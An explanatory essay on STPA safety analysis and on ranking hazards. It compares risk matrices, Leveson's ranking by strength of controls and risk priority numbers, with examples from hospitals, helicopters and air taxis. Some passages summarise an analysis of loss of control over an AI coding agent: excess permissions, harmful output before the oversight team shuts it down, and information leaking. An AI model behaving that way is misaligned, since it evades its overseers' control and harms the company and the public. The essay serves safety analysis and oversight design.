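Leveson and Thomas define a hazard by the worst case, so a hazard counts no matter how rare the conditions that would turn it into a loss. Rare scenarios are listed too. A physician might go off duty just as the duty doctor's pager fails and the nurse in charge is dealing with a fire alarm. This might happen once in twenty years, but it would still get a row in the same table as the late blood pressure readings, which could happen on any busy afternoon.

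In step 3, a team leaves out any action that it finds couldn't lead to a hazard, like the late request from the quarry's remote operator. But no step tells it to remove an item because the item is unlikely or because a safeguard already exists. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat every unsafe control action as relevant in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, and warn that overlooking any of them may raise questions about whether the results are accurate and complete. A team that takes this warning seriously will find it much easier to add a doubtful item than to defend leaving it out.

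Leveson and Thomas suggest that a team that has ranked its losses can prioritise its results by using the links between the two. This reorders the list without shortening it.

### Losses and level of detail

The team also makes two choices that affect the list's length before it looks for unsafe actions. One is which losses to include. Any stakeholder can add a loss, and teams include many kinds. El Badaoui and colleagues analysed the operation of electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, sometimes called air taxis. Their losses include death and injury, but also customer satisfaction and the operator's business goals. A delay that endangers nobody can then count as a loss because it leaves passengers dissatisfied.

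Each loss a team adds makes more of the system's behaviour count as hazardous. The coding-agent researchers included the company's reputation and revenue among their six losses. One of their unsafe control actions is that the agent doesn't write code when an engineer gives it a valid instruction. A team concerned only with injuries would probably not have listed this, though a company may have good reason to care about its revenue.

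The other choice is how much detail to put in the control structure. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with little detail. They group two or three pilots as one flight crew, and begin with broad actions such as a climb instead of every button and lever in the cockpit. In their example, the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to objects on the ground becomes ten more specific hazards once they consider braking, accelerating and steering separately.

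Suppose the hospital's team replaces "orders treatment" with five actions: ordering blood tests, choosing an antibiotic, setting the dose, ordering fluids and stopping the drugs. The system now has nine control actions and, at 48 each, 432 scenarios, although nothing on the ward has changed. Some of the new scenarios would be useful, since a physician can choose the right drug and still get the dose wrong. But the team could keep dividing actions, and the multiplication provides no criterion for when to stop.

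The coding-agent researchers deliberately kept their model at a high level because they judged that modelling monitoring, code review, access control and several other functions in full would make the diagram too dense for their purpose. Their 250 scenarios therefore come from an already simplified version of the system.

### What AI adds

An aircraft's brake controller has a narrow job, and engineers can describe the conditions it works in. A general-purpose AI model may summarise a contract and then write a program, so a list of its contexts has no obvious end. Even a model with one job may encounter people unlike those in its training data.

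Unusual cases are also harder to dismiss when a system is used on many people. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to two machine-learning systems, one that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs and one that identifies faces for the police. They calculate that a police system with 99.9% accuracy would misidentify about 5,400 of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults if it were used on all of them.

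Many losses from such a system are social or legal. A wrongful arrest harms one person, but some of the harm from facial recognition is visible only across a whole society. Jatho and colleagues divided their losses into these two groups because they found a few focused losses easier to work with than one long, mixed list. They also note that social losses often affect many stakeholders and are hard to attribute to one misbehaving component. An analyst covering such a loss may have to look for its causes almost everywhere in the control structure.

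A trained model also makes it harder to decide when step 4 is finished. The team has to ask what a controller might wrongly believe that would lead to a bad decision. An engineer can answer this for a thermostat or a brake controller by starting from a list of the variables in its program, but nobody can make such a list for a trained model. Jatho and colleagues found that a team without a traditional software specification can spend a lot of time moving between levels of abstraction.

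Besides the patient on the beta blocker, the hospital's team could suggest a patient with a pacemaker, or an athlete whose pulse is naturally slow. The team couldn't rule out either case by reading the model, so it would have to test both or leave them on the list.

Including people and organisations in the analysis makes the lists longer still. In the coding-agent analysis, 16 of the 22 unsafe control actions belong to the engineer or the oversight team, and only six to the agent. Jatho and colleagues treated the team that develops the facial recognition system as a controller, so choosing how to measure success became a control action. People also have discretion and change their behaviour in response to the system, which adds scenarios that an analysis of a purely mechanical system wouldn't need. In the prescription-drug example, doctors who worry about their own ratings may refuse to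 give a patient the treatment that would work best.

Finally, the analysis goes out of date when the model changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old version. If the hospital installed a new version every three months, the team would each time have to recheck at least the 48 scenarios about raising alerts. That would be at least 192 checks a year, even if the list stayed the same length. If a new version could also order blood tests, the team would have another control action to analyse.

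### Counts from other analyses

Published counts of unsafe control actions vary widely. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), which combined STPA with the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, identified 27 for a fully automated vehicle. *Utilization of risk priority number to systems-theoretic process analysis* (Kim, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2020) identified 130, before any were screened out, for a system that compresses gas on the seabed.

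| Analysis | System | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | AI coding agent inside a company | 22 |
| *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* | Fully automated vehicle | 27 |
| Jatho and colleagues | Facial recognition for the police | 32 |
| Kim and colleagues | Subsea gas compression | 130 |
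| El Badaoui and colleagues | Electric air taxis | 318 |

The table can't show whether AI makes the lists longer. The analyses of AI and automated driving have the three lowest counts, but all three restricted what they examined. Jatho and colleagues examined only two or three control loops in each system, and the automated-vehicle study first identified its control actions at a high level of abstraction. El Badaoui and colleagues say that the number of results depends on the level of detail as well as on the complexity of the system. No study in the table analysed the same system with and without AI, so the reasons for thinking that AI lengthens a list remain the ones given above.

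For the same reason, the length of a hazard list is a poor guide to danger. The air taxi's list is fourteen times as long as the coding agent's, but that doesn't mean the air taxi is fourteen times as dangerous.

The number of scenarios per unsafe control action is a little more consistent. Kim and colleagues identified 976 loss scenarios, between seven and eight per unsafe control action, compared with about 11 per action in the coding-agent analysis. At those rates, the 318 unsafe control actions for air taxis would lead to between 2,400 and 3,600 scenarios.

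A short list of hazards can still lead to a long list of requirements. Becker and colleagues started with only five hazards for their lane-centering system and arrived at 73 safety requirements by combining STPA with a failure mode and effects analysis.

### Breadth, repetition and vagueness

Some of the length is useful. Each of the four scenarios for the hospital's missing alert needs a different remedy, so if the team cut one, it would overlook a problem that the other remedies wouldn't solve.

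Other entries mostly repeat each other. In the coding-agent analysis, one unsafe control action is that the engineer fails to change the agent's permissions when they exceed what its task requires. Another is that the engineer changes them too late, after the agent has completed the task. In both cases the agent has excess permissions while it works, and a rule that permissions must match the task before it begins would cover both. The four types of unsafe action encourage this repetition because an action taken too late is also missing until then.

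Entries with similar wording can describe different problems, though. The same analysis lists the shutdown of a normally operating copy of the agent twice in identical words, once for the engineer and once for the oversight team. The engineer might select the wrong copy, while the oversight team might respond to a false alarm. These causes need different remedies, so deleting one of the entries could hide a problem.

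Vague entries are worse than repeated ones because almost anything can fit under them. If the hospital had a hazard called "staff respond inadequately to sepsis", nearly every complaint about the ward would qualify. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard should define what unsafe means. They say teams that wrote hazards like "aircraft experiences an unsafe state" struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases, so a vague hazard can make a list less complete as well as longer.

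Weak links between entries cause similar trouble. The coding-agent researchers link the agent's failure to write code to two hazards: safeguards that don't match the model's abilities, and someone giving the agent a problem beyond what the company has validated it for. It's hard to see how an agent that writes no code would bring about either. The failure may still matter to the company, but a reviewer who followed the link would look at the wrong problem.

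### What a long list does to a team

As a rule of thumb, Leveson and Thomas advise grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten. They warn that a longer list is hard to review and makes omissions harder to notice. The facial recognition analysis had 21 hazards even after repeated consolidation, at least twice the recommended number. Jatho and colleagues remark that large hazard lists are easy to produce and that a team needs constant reminders to include only the necessary detail.

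People who have worked with the later lists describe similar difficulties. Kim and colleagues say that too many hazards can make the results hard for stakeholders to use, and El Badaoui and colleagues say that managing the results takes significant time and effort. These are practitioners' judgements, not measurements of attention, but they come from quite different industries, and both teams thought the problem serious enough to design a procedure for it.

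If each of the hospital's 80 questions took 15 minutes, roughly as long as in the project that Thomas described, the experts would need about 20 hours to answer them. Deciding what to do about the 240 resulting scenarios, at 10 minutes each, would take about 40 more. Some of these experts would be physicians whom the ward also needs.

A reviewer reading the 180th scenario of the afternoon is in much the same position as the physician with more alerts than she can read. The reviewer may pass over a serious scenario because the previous twenty were trivial, and is also unlikely to notice that the list omits patients who arrive from another hospital without their earlier readings.

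## The case for leaving likelihood out of the ranking

A hospital with 240 scenarios can't deal with them all at once, so its team needs an order to work in. Teams usually rank scenarios by severity and likelihood. Leveson and some of her students and colleagues keep severity but distrust likelihood, and would replace it with a judgement of how well the designers can control the hazard. With their method, the team removes a scenario from the list only if the designers find a way to make it impossible, but the team does learn where to start.

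### The standard risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other. The analyst chooses a category on each side, and the cell where they meet gives the level of risk. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), takes her example from MIL-STD-882E, the United States military's standard for system safety:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
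|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The matrix is popular for good reasons. For *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) interviewed 23 people who deal with risk in American defence, including safety engineers, programme managers and contractors. Some praised the matrix because everybody understands it and it quickly draws senior managers' attention to the largest risks.

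The ranking depends heavily on the probability estimate, though. A catastrophic event is a high risk if it is occasional but only a medium risk if it is improbable, the same rating as a negligible event that happens frequently. An analyst who thinks a deadly accident is improbable can therefore move it most of the way down the list without changing the system.

### Why Leveson distrusts probability

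Engineers usually estimate probabilities from past records. Leveson objects that a company generally builds a new system because the existing ones are no longer good enough, so the records describe designs the new one is meant to replace. Even if the design stays the same, its surroundings and the way people use it change.

Gregorian and Yoo, two military officers whose thesis Leveson supervised, give the example of the Boeing 787. Boeing chose a new lithium-ion battery to save weight and predicted 10 million flight hours between battery failures. In 2013, the aircraft had two battery fires within 52,000 flight hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two fires are a small sample, but if the prediction had been right and the failures independent, the chance of two in so few hours would have been about 1 in 74,000.

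The likelihood of software and design flaws is even harder to estimate, because they have no failure rate to look up. The official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of flight information on the pilots' displays as catastrophic but improbable, relying on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Duplicate hardware helps when one unit wears out, but if the design is wrong, both units share the flaw. Rigorous development can't ensure that developers think of every requirement, and Leveson says that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. The "improbable" rating was therefore an estimate for the hardware alone. When Leveson's colleagues applied STPA to the helicopter, they found realistic and fairly likely scenarios for every failure that the assessment had dismissed as improbable.

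The Black Hawk entry also illustrates her complaint that matrices often rate component failures when they should rate hazards. A blank display is a failure, whereas the hazard is that the crew loses control or flies too close to the ground, which can also happen with every display working. Similarly, the official assessment covered damage to the auxiliary power unit, which helps to power the de-icing of the rotor blades if a generator stops. STPA also identified the case where the crew doesn't switch the unit's power on, so the blades ice over even though the unit is undamaged.

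Rating failures one at a time also misses the danger of failures that occur together. A crew in poor visibility might cope with losing its altitude reading, or its heading, or its radio. Assessors often assume that the crew will react correctly, so each loss gets a low rating. A crew that loses all three at once may crash, but the matrix has no entry for that combination. There are too many possible combinations to check them all.

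Leveson doesn't trust people to estimate likelihood by judgement either. She draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people estimate risk. People often treat an event as unlikely because they can't easily think of a way it could happen. They also underrate slow changes compared with dramatic ones. The hospital's staff might worry about the sepsis model crashing but give little thought to its threshold becoming less suitable as the mix of patients gradually changes.

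Risk matrices also have a mathematical problem. Leveson cites the risk analyst Anthony Cox, who found that a matrix can do worse than chance when the more severe events are also the rarer ones. Suppose a simple matrix divides probability at 50% a year and damage at $50 million. Event A has a 65% chance of doing $10 million of damage, so the matrix rates it medium (likely but minor). Event B has a 38% chance of doing $37 million, so the matrix rates it low (unlikely and minor). On average, A costs $6.5 million a year and B about $14 million, so a team that followed the matrix would start with the event that has the smaller expected loss.

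Leveson's practical evidence is thinner. She calls it anecdotal, and knows of no scientific evaluation of how accurate risk matrices are. Her most striking case is a naval vessel whose operators relied on the official risk assessment and ignored an STPA of its positioning system. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that Leveson says sounds like one of the STPA scenarios. But a longer list of scenarios is more likely to include one that resembles the next accident. The match suggests that the analysts had thought of the collision, but it doesn't show whether they, or anyone using Leveson's ranking, would have put it near the top.

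### Ranking by severity and strength of control

In Leveson's alternative, stakeholders first rank the losses by importance. Each hazard takes its severity from the losses it can lead to. The team then uses STPA to find the scenarios that could lead to each hazard, and identifies the best available control for each cause. The most urgent items combine a severe loss with weak controls.

She suggests four levels of control, shown here with examples from the hospital:

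| What the control can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the cause through design | The software sends alerts to whoever is on duty, so none can go to a physician who has gone home |
| Make the cause rarer through design | Bedside monitors write readings straight into the record, so fewer arrive late |
| Detect the cause and limit its effects | The software passes an unacknowledged alert to another doctor |
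| Rely on training and procedures | The ward teaches nurses to enter readings immediately |

One unsafe action can have causes at several levels. In Leveson's example, a helicopter crew doesn't press the pedals far enough to counter the twisting force of the main rotor. If the instruments are faulty, the designers can add backups. If the instruments work but don't show enough, the designers can improve the display. If the pilots misunderstand how the controls will respond, a better display may help, but the pilots will also need training. An ordinary matrix would have a single entry, "Crew error, remote", and nobody could tell from it which of these fixes was needed.

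A team can also rank without likelihood early in the design process, when it makes its most important choices, changes are cheap, and there is hardly any data. Leveson describes a NASA project that had to compare hundreds of possible designs for human space missions, many using technology that had never flown. Specialists rated how effective, costly and difficult each safety measure would be, and the team combined these ratings with severity to rank the designs.

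For another NASA project, which added software tools to air traffic control, her team asked how much each change might weaken existing safety. For example, they asked whether controllers would keep the skills needed to take over from the software. The hospital could ask the same about nurses who stop looking for sepsis because the model does it.

By 2026, Leveson had put the principle more strongly, writing that risk in STAMP depends on the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints, not on the probability and severity of failures.

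She calls the four levels a rough guide, and the hospital example shows one of their limits. Sending alerts to the doctor on duty eliminates a cause, so it belongs at the top level. Passing on unacknowledged alerts is two levels lower, although it would probably protect more patients. Ranking one cause at a time can undervalue a control that works against many causes.

### Scoring 67 helicopter scenarios

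Gregorian and Yoo turned these levels into a scale of "mitigation effectiveness". A measure scores 3 if it makes the cause rarer through design, 2 if it detects the cause and prompts a response, and 1 if it consists of training or procedures. If the designers can remove the cause completely, the scenario counts as eliminated and gets no score.

To get a combined score, the team adds the best score at each level, so the maximum is 6. More measures at the same level don't raise the score, because Gregorian and Yoo think that putting a number on their extra benefit would be no better than guessing a probability.

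They tried the scale on an imaginary military helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot on board. In one scenario, the operator misunderstands the state of the flight controls. Two systems that detect trouble score 2 each and better training scores 1, which gives a total of 3. In another, faulty wiring blocks the operator's commands, and duplicate wiring also scores 3.

The team scores severity again after adding the measures, from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for negligible. Gregorian and Yoo explain why with the example of a mountain path. A guard rail makes a fall less likely, but anyone who falls will probably still die, whereas a safety net makes the fall less harmful. They give each measure its own severity score, take the average and round it down.

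They analysed only the commands that pass between the operator and the aircraft's software, which gave them 67 scenarios:

| Combined effectiveness | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Eliminated | 30 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 4 or 5 | 17 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 1 or 2 | 2 |

If the designers adopted every measure, 45% of the scenarios would disappear and only two of the rest would still be catastrophic. In one of these, the operator forgets to disarm a weapon after an attack.

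These are predictions about an aircraft that doesn't exist, and Gregorian and Yoo concede that a real project is unlikely to adopt every measure. They also had no conventional risk assessment of the same aircraft to compare theirs with. Some of the eliminations look optimistic. They count the danger from a pilot's collapse as eliminated because the aircraft would detect the collapse and then fly itself or let someone take over remotely. But in other scenarios in the analysis, an enemy jams the remote signal or interferes with the autonomous mode, and a pilot who collapsed during such an attack would still be in danger.

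The arithmetic can also make the remaining harm look worse when safeguards are added. One hazard in the thesis is that an aircraft flying without a pilot receives inadequate commands. Remote control alone would reduce the severity to negligible (a score of 4), while autonomous flight and training would each reduce it only to marginal (a score of 3). The three scores average 3.33, which rounds down to marginal, so the hazard is rated as more severe with all three safeguards than with remote control alone.

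Adding the levels together also lets warnings and training score the same as a design change, as happened with the misunderstood controls and the faulty wiring. Leveson warns that the categories in an ordinary matrix only show an order and can't support sophisticated calculations. The same is true of these scores. Gregorian and Yoo chose the simple scale because it would be easy to use, but acknowledge that the real gaps between levels may be much larger.

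### When nearly everything is severe

Severity did little to separate the scenarios in this case. Before any measures were in place, 48 of the 67 scenarios were catastrophic, 14 critical and 5 marginal. All 25 scenarios about flying the aircraft were catastrophic, so a team that ranked by severity alone couldn't have put them in any order. After Gregorian and Yoo scored the measures, 8 of the 25 counted as eliminated and the rest were spread over six cells of the matrix. The ranking can therefore separate hazards that are all severe, but only if the judgements about the measures are sound.

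Many AI hazards will probably bunch together in the same way, because STPA defines a hazard by its worst case and it's hard to set an upper limit on what a general-purpose model might do. Leveson acknowledges that when consequences are uncertain, assuming the worst makes every event severe, while assuming the expected outcome may be too optimistic.

The severity of a hazard also depends on whose losses the team counts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* deliberately keeps an AI company's losses separate from society's. If someone steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, but everyone else may face the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. Judging severity may therefore be difficult for AI systems, although Leveson treats it as the easy half of the ranking.

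### Does likelihood come back in?

A sceptic could say that Leveson still uses probability implicitly, because a control that makes a cause rarer lowers its likelihood by definition. Her 2019 paper has a section on translating the strength of controls into likelihood. Gregorian and Yoo match each band of their scale with a probability category from the military standard, so that a score of 6 corresponds to "improbable". They would rather use effectiveness alone, but included the match for organisations that aren't ready to give up probability.

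Leveson admits that her method assumes stronger controls will make hazards less likely. She argues that making this assumption is still better than applying old hardware failure rates to a new system and inventing probabilities for everything else.

The reply is good because engineers can check a control more easily than a forecast. The hospital can send a test alert at a change of shift and see whether a doctor answers, but nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in 10 million hours until the system has run for a very long time. Also, a team that overrates a control has at least built something, whereas a team that wrongly calls a hazard improbable may have done nothing about it.

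Judgments about controls can still be manipulated. Gregorian and Yoo's interviewees described colleagues who lowered a risk rating to avoid displeasing a manager, and rating effectiveness wouldn't stop them. Gregorian and Yoo recommend that the people who design and score the measures not also judge how much those measures reduce severity.

The argument is weaker when a team does have relevant records. At the hospital, late blood pressure readings are far more common than a dead pager during a fire alarm. Both could lead to a death, and their controls might be about equally strong, so Leveson's ranking could rank them equally. Any nurse on the ward would know to fix the late readings first, and the team should take her judgment into account. Leveson does accept that engineers can calculate how much a backup reduces the likelihood of a known hardware failure.

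The claim that software has no failure rate is also weaker for AI. The hospital could run its model on old records and find, say, that it misses one septic patient in ten, which would measure a flaw in the model's design. But that miss rate would apply only to that version of the model and to similar patients, and it might be much higher for patients on beta blockers. A missed alert also leads to a hazard only if nobody else notices the patient in time. The miss rate would help the team choose between models, but it wouldn't be the probability of H-1, the hazard that a septic patient goes untreated for more than an hour.

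The most defensible version of Leveson's position therefore allows some use of likelihood. A team shouldn't neglect a severe hazard because someone guessed it was unlikely, but it can use good local records to choose between hazards that are otherwise equal.

### Leaving the ranking to the developer

The coding-agent researchers went further and didn't rank their findings at all. They argue that rating severity and likelihood requires records of how often things go wrong and models of what would follow, which AI companies don't publish. Estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they were. They offer their results as a list of candidates, which a developer could rank using its own incident histories, monitoring volumes and records of how much work its reviewers complete.

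The researchers' argument differs from Leveson's. She doubts that past frequencies can predict the behaviour of a new system, whoever holds the data. The researchers object to guessing without data, and expect that a developer could estimate likelihood better. They are also more cautious than she is about severity, which they decline to estimate as well.

In practice, they couldn't avoid such judgements entirely. When they applied FRAM, a method that studies how ordinary variations in work combine, they dropped one possible pattern, in which information leaked out as a side effect of the agent's work, because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. This was a judgement about the strength of the controls, much like the ones Leveson recommends, and it didn't require incident data.

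The researchers could perhaps have gone further and offered a rough order. Their coding agent can produce harmful output before the oversight team shuts it down, for example because the decision procedure is slow or a warning arrives late. An outsider can't say how often either happens at a particular company, but can say that a system that blocks a dangerous command before it runs protects better than a reviewer who reads about it afterwards. An order based on such comparisons would have been more useful to a developer than no order, as long as the researchers explained its basis.

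Leaving the ranking to developers also has a drawback, because the company that would have to pay for a control then decides how urgent it is. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose that companies publish summary figures and give the details to an independent auditor in confidence. The figures would include how long it takes to act on an alert, how the volume of AI-written code compares with the reviewers' capacity, and how many exceptions to the security rules have built up. Most of these figures describe the condition of the controls, not the frequency of accidents, so an auditor could use them for a ranking like Leveson's.

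### Putting numbers on AI risk

Some researchers do estimate the likelihood of harm from AI. The coding-agent paper, which has a co-author from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes how SaferAI did this in 2025 for cyberattacks by criminals who use AI. The method divides an attack into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities into an overall estimate.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a company's network by email (all numbers here are invented). Once inside, he has a 50% chance of taking over an important server, and then a 40% chance of locking the company's files before anyone stops him. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance of success. If criminals make 500 attempts a year and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI improves the emails enough to raise the chance of getting in to 30%, the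 chance of success becomes 6% and the expected damage $30 million. The model estimates the harm that AI adds and shows where a defence would help most.

Analysts can estimate the likelihood of cyberattacks because they have decades of reports about real ones. They can take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but they still have to judge how much AI changes each step.

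The coding-agent researchers say that none of this carries over to a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system. Nobody has agreed on the steps that would lead to one, and none has happened, so there is no past rate to use. Tests of whether a model is inclined to behave dangerously are too immature to supply the missing probabilities. Researchers measured how often AI agents misbehaved in tests in 2026, but it's unclear whether those frequencies could serve as likelihoods outside the tests, where the agents' tasks, permissions and safeguards may differ.

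A clean record doesn't prove that the risk is low. Suppose a company's agent has worked for 1,000 days without a catastrophe, and each day carries the same independent risk. The company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 0.3% a day, and a daily risk of 0.3% would mean about one catastrophe a year. The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes over the 1,000 days, so if the company installs a new model, it has to start counting again.

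## The case for scoring findings and setting some aside

A company that receives an unranked list of scenarios must still choose which ones its engineers will work on first and which they may never reach. People who favour scoring want the company to make that choice openly. Berger (2024) points out in *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, that STPA can return hundreds or thousands of findings that all appear equally important. The people who turn these findings into requirements may then spend as long on a trivial one as on a deadly one.

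Suppose the hospital's team reads its 240 scenarios in the order it wrote them and runs out of time after 150. It has then set 90 scenarios aside without choosing them or recording why. To score the scenarios, the team would have to state what makes one matter more than another and apply the same test to all of them. A nurse or an auditor could then challenge any score.

The need to prioritize findings is greater when the system already exists. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) analysed the backup cooling for a spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. In one scenario, flooding or radiation keeps an operator from reaching valves he has to open by hand. The designers of a new plant could put the valves elsewhere, but the owners of an existing one have fewer options. Koivisto thinks they probably can't deal with every scenario on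 the list, and suggests risk priority numbers as a "crude prioritization".

### The traditional number and its faults

Engineers have long used the risk priority number in failure mode and effects analysis. They usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time, then multiply the three ratings. A failure rated 8, 3 and 5 scores 120 out of a possible 1,000.

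The calculation takes seconds, but the ratings only show an order, like the scores for the helicopter's safeguards. The formula treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a 4, though nobody has established that it is. A deadly failure that is rare and fairly easy to detect (10 × 2 × 3) scores 60, and so does a nuisance that happens more often and is a little harder to detect (3 × 5 × 4). A manager who sees only the two totals would think the failures equally urgent.

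The scale also has large gaps. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible scores, and the second highest is 900, so two scores can differ by 100 points because a single rating differs by one. The occurrence rating also requires a frequency, which Leveson argues nobody has for the software in a new design.

### A score in two stages

Kim and colleagues examined the strengths and limits of the traditional number before adapting it to STPA. They proposed three new criteria and added two substeps to each of STPA's steps 3 and 4. Analysts score the unsafe control actions and screen out the least critical. They then look for scenarios, score those as well, and rank them or screen them out.

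Berger sets out the two formulas. For an unsafe control action, the score is:

severity × available time to respond × strength of knowledge

For a scenario, it is:

score of the unsafe control action × likelihood × strength of knowledge about the scenario

Each rating goes from 1 to 5, so the first score can reach 125 and the second 3,125. Two criteria have slightly misleading names, because a high rating for time means the loss follows quickly, and a high rating for knowledge means the analysts know little.

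The knowledge rating is the best idea in the scheme. With an ordinary risk matrix, an analyst who knows little about a hazard can call it improbable and so move it down the list, whereas in this scheme admitting ignorance moves it up. But the rating only works if analysts realise how little they know. The assessors who called the loss of a Black Hawk's flight displays improbable would presumably have rated their knowledge as strong.

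Likelihood counts only at the second stage, so a team can't discard an unsafe control action just because it seems rare. The time rating is less reassuring. It is low for losses that develop slowly, because people have time to respond, but they will respond only if they notice the problem. The hospital's committee might not notice its threshold becoming outdated, because the monthly report doesn't count missed patients. The first formula has no rating for how hard a problem is to detect, so a slow problem that nobody notices could score lower than a sudden, obvious one.

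Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on their subsea gas compression system:

| | Identified | Screened out | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 130 | 38 | 92 |
| Loss scenarios | 976 | 258 | 718 |

Both lists shrank by a little over a quarter. If a team needs ten minutes to decide what to do about each scenario, as in the hospital example, dropping 258 scenarios saves 43 hours. But rating the 1,106 findings at two minutes each takes 37 hours, which uses up most of the saving. The remaining 718 scenarios may still be too many for a team that couldn't cope with 976.

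These times are guesses, but Berger's experience supports the same conclusion. She found that scoring shifts work to estimating the ratings without reducing the total. She thinks the benefit comes later, when a team uses the results to set safety goals or change the design. She also thinks that people who know the system well must take part throughout for the team to set aside the right findings, and their time is usually the scarcest.

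Berger and colleagues used the same approach on the digital controls for the feedwater system at the Olkiluoto nuclear plant, also in Finland. *Applying priority informed STPA to a nuclear I&C system* (2024) reports that 18 control actions led to more than 140 unsafe control actions and 400 scenarios, and that risk priority numbers were useful for screening and ranking them. The 38 and 258 findings in the gas compression study were less critical by the scheme's own ratings. Checking whether any of them mattered would require comparing them with a judgement made another way, or waiting to see whether accidents occurred.

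### How one rating can reverse the order

The hospital's team could apply the first formula to two of its unsafe control actions. The ratings here are invented.

| Unsafe control action | Severity | Time | Knowledge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee keeps the old threshold after the hospital's patients have changed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| The physician dismisses an alert while the patient has sepsis and is not on treatment | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |

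The team gives the threshold a 5 for severity because it could harm many patients, and the dismissal a 4 because it harms one at a time. The threshold gets only a 2 for time because the change in patients takes months, whereas a patient whose alert is dismissed may have only an hour. The team also knows more about dismissals, since physicians dismiss alerts every day, and the dismissal scores slightly higher overall.

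One member then objects to the rating of 2. She says the committee may have months to notice the change, but the first septic patient who scores just under the old threshold has only hours. The others partly agree and raise the rating to 3. The threshold now scores 45 and ranks well above the dismissal.

The members had no new information about the hospital. They disagreed about when the clock for "time to respond" should start, and both readings are reasonable. If the team had already decided to drop everything below 31, one debatable number would have led it to discard the finding it rated more severe.

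A one-point change also has more effect at the bottom of the scale. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while going from 4 to 5 adds a quarter. Any scoring mistake carries over into the second stage, because each scenario starts from the score of its unsafe control action. If that action's score rises from 30 to 45, the score of every scenario under it rises by half.

Scores can still separate findings when the gap is large. If another unsafe control action had scored 4, changing a single rating could not have put it above the dismissal. It makes sense to treat 30 and 32 as a tie, and to set the cut-off low enough that a one-point disagreement can't push a serious finding below it.

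### Ranking the air taxi findings

El Badaoui and colleagues wanted a ranking that depended less on one team's opinions. In their air taxi analysis, they combined the severity of the loss, the controller's position in the hierarchy, and the judgement of outside experts.

They divided each of their five losses into four grades, from catastrophic to minor. That made 20 outcomes, which the aviation regulator, the air traffic service and companies in the industry ranked in a series of workshops. The deaths of everyone involved scored 20 and the complete loss of the aircraft 17. A serious loss of customer satisfaction scored 12, two points more than minor injuries. Each unsafe control action takes the score of the worst outcome it could lead to without added safeguards.

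The second number depends on who takes the action. The regulator is at the top of the control structure and gets a 6, and the pilot in command is at the bottom and gets a 1. El Badaoui and colleagues reason that a mistake by the regulator can affect every landing site, operator and pilot below it. The formula is:

severity-impact factor = severity before mitigation × controller's impact factor

Multiplying severity by a factor for each controller can produce strange comparisons. In one unsafe control action, the regulator issues a certificate too late for a scheduled flight. The worst result is commercial, with a severity of 12, and the regulator's factor of 6 raises the score to 72. In another, the pilot asks to land too late while descending towards a busy aerodrome in poor visibility. People could die, so the severity is 20, but the pilot's factor of 1 leaves the score at 20. No pilot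 action can score more than 20 out of 120 on this measure. El Badaoui and colleagues defend the pilot's low factor on the grounds that they were studying the whole operation and not just the flight. They concede that a single factor for each controller may misrepresent the influence of particular actions, and suggest assessing each action separately in future.

The experts rate every unsafe control action from 1 to 3 on how much it would disrupt operations, how critical it is, how hard it is to detect, and how many other stakeholders it affects. The fifth factor, likelihood, is 1 or 0, depending on whether existing regulations already deal with the problem. This factor is closer to Leveson's strength of control than to a probability, although a regulation may have little effect in the cockpit. The experts ranked the late landing request far above the late certificate, which partly corrects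 the odd result.

The scheme puts each unsafe control action's five ratings on a common scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up. It then changes the ratings at random by up to 10% in either direction, 1,000 times, and recalculates the ranking each time. El Badaoui and colleagues take each action's average rank and add the standard deviation of its ranks, which measures how much they varied between runs.

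This simulation tests whether small errors in the experts' judgements would change the order of the findings. They say that it also makes the judgements less subjective, which seems doubtful. Experts who disagree on a three-point scale differ by at least a whole point, and a 10% change can't turn a 2 into a 3. Two experts who ranked the same findings put two of them in opposite orders. If all the experts share a blind spot, a thousand runs will all reproduce it. A likelihood of 0 doesn't vary at all, because 10% of 0 is 0.

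Another problem is that adding the standard deviation moves findings with unstable ranks down the list, because rank 1 is the most urgent. Kim's knowledge rating moves uncertain findings up, which seems much safer for a hazard list.

The last step is a matrix with the severity-impact factor along one side and the experts' ranking, turned round so that higher means more urgent, along the other. The findings were distributed like this:

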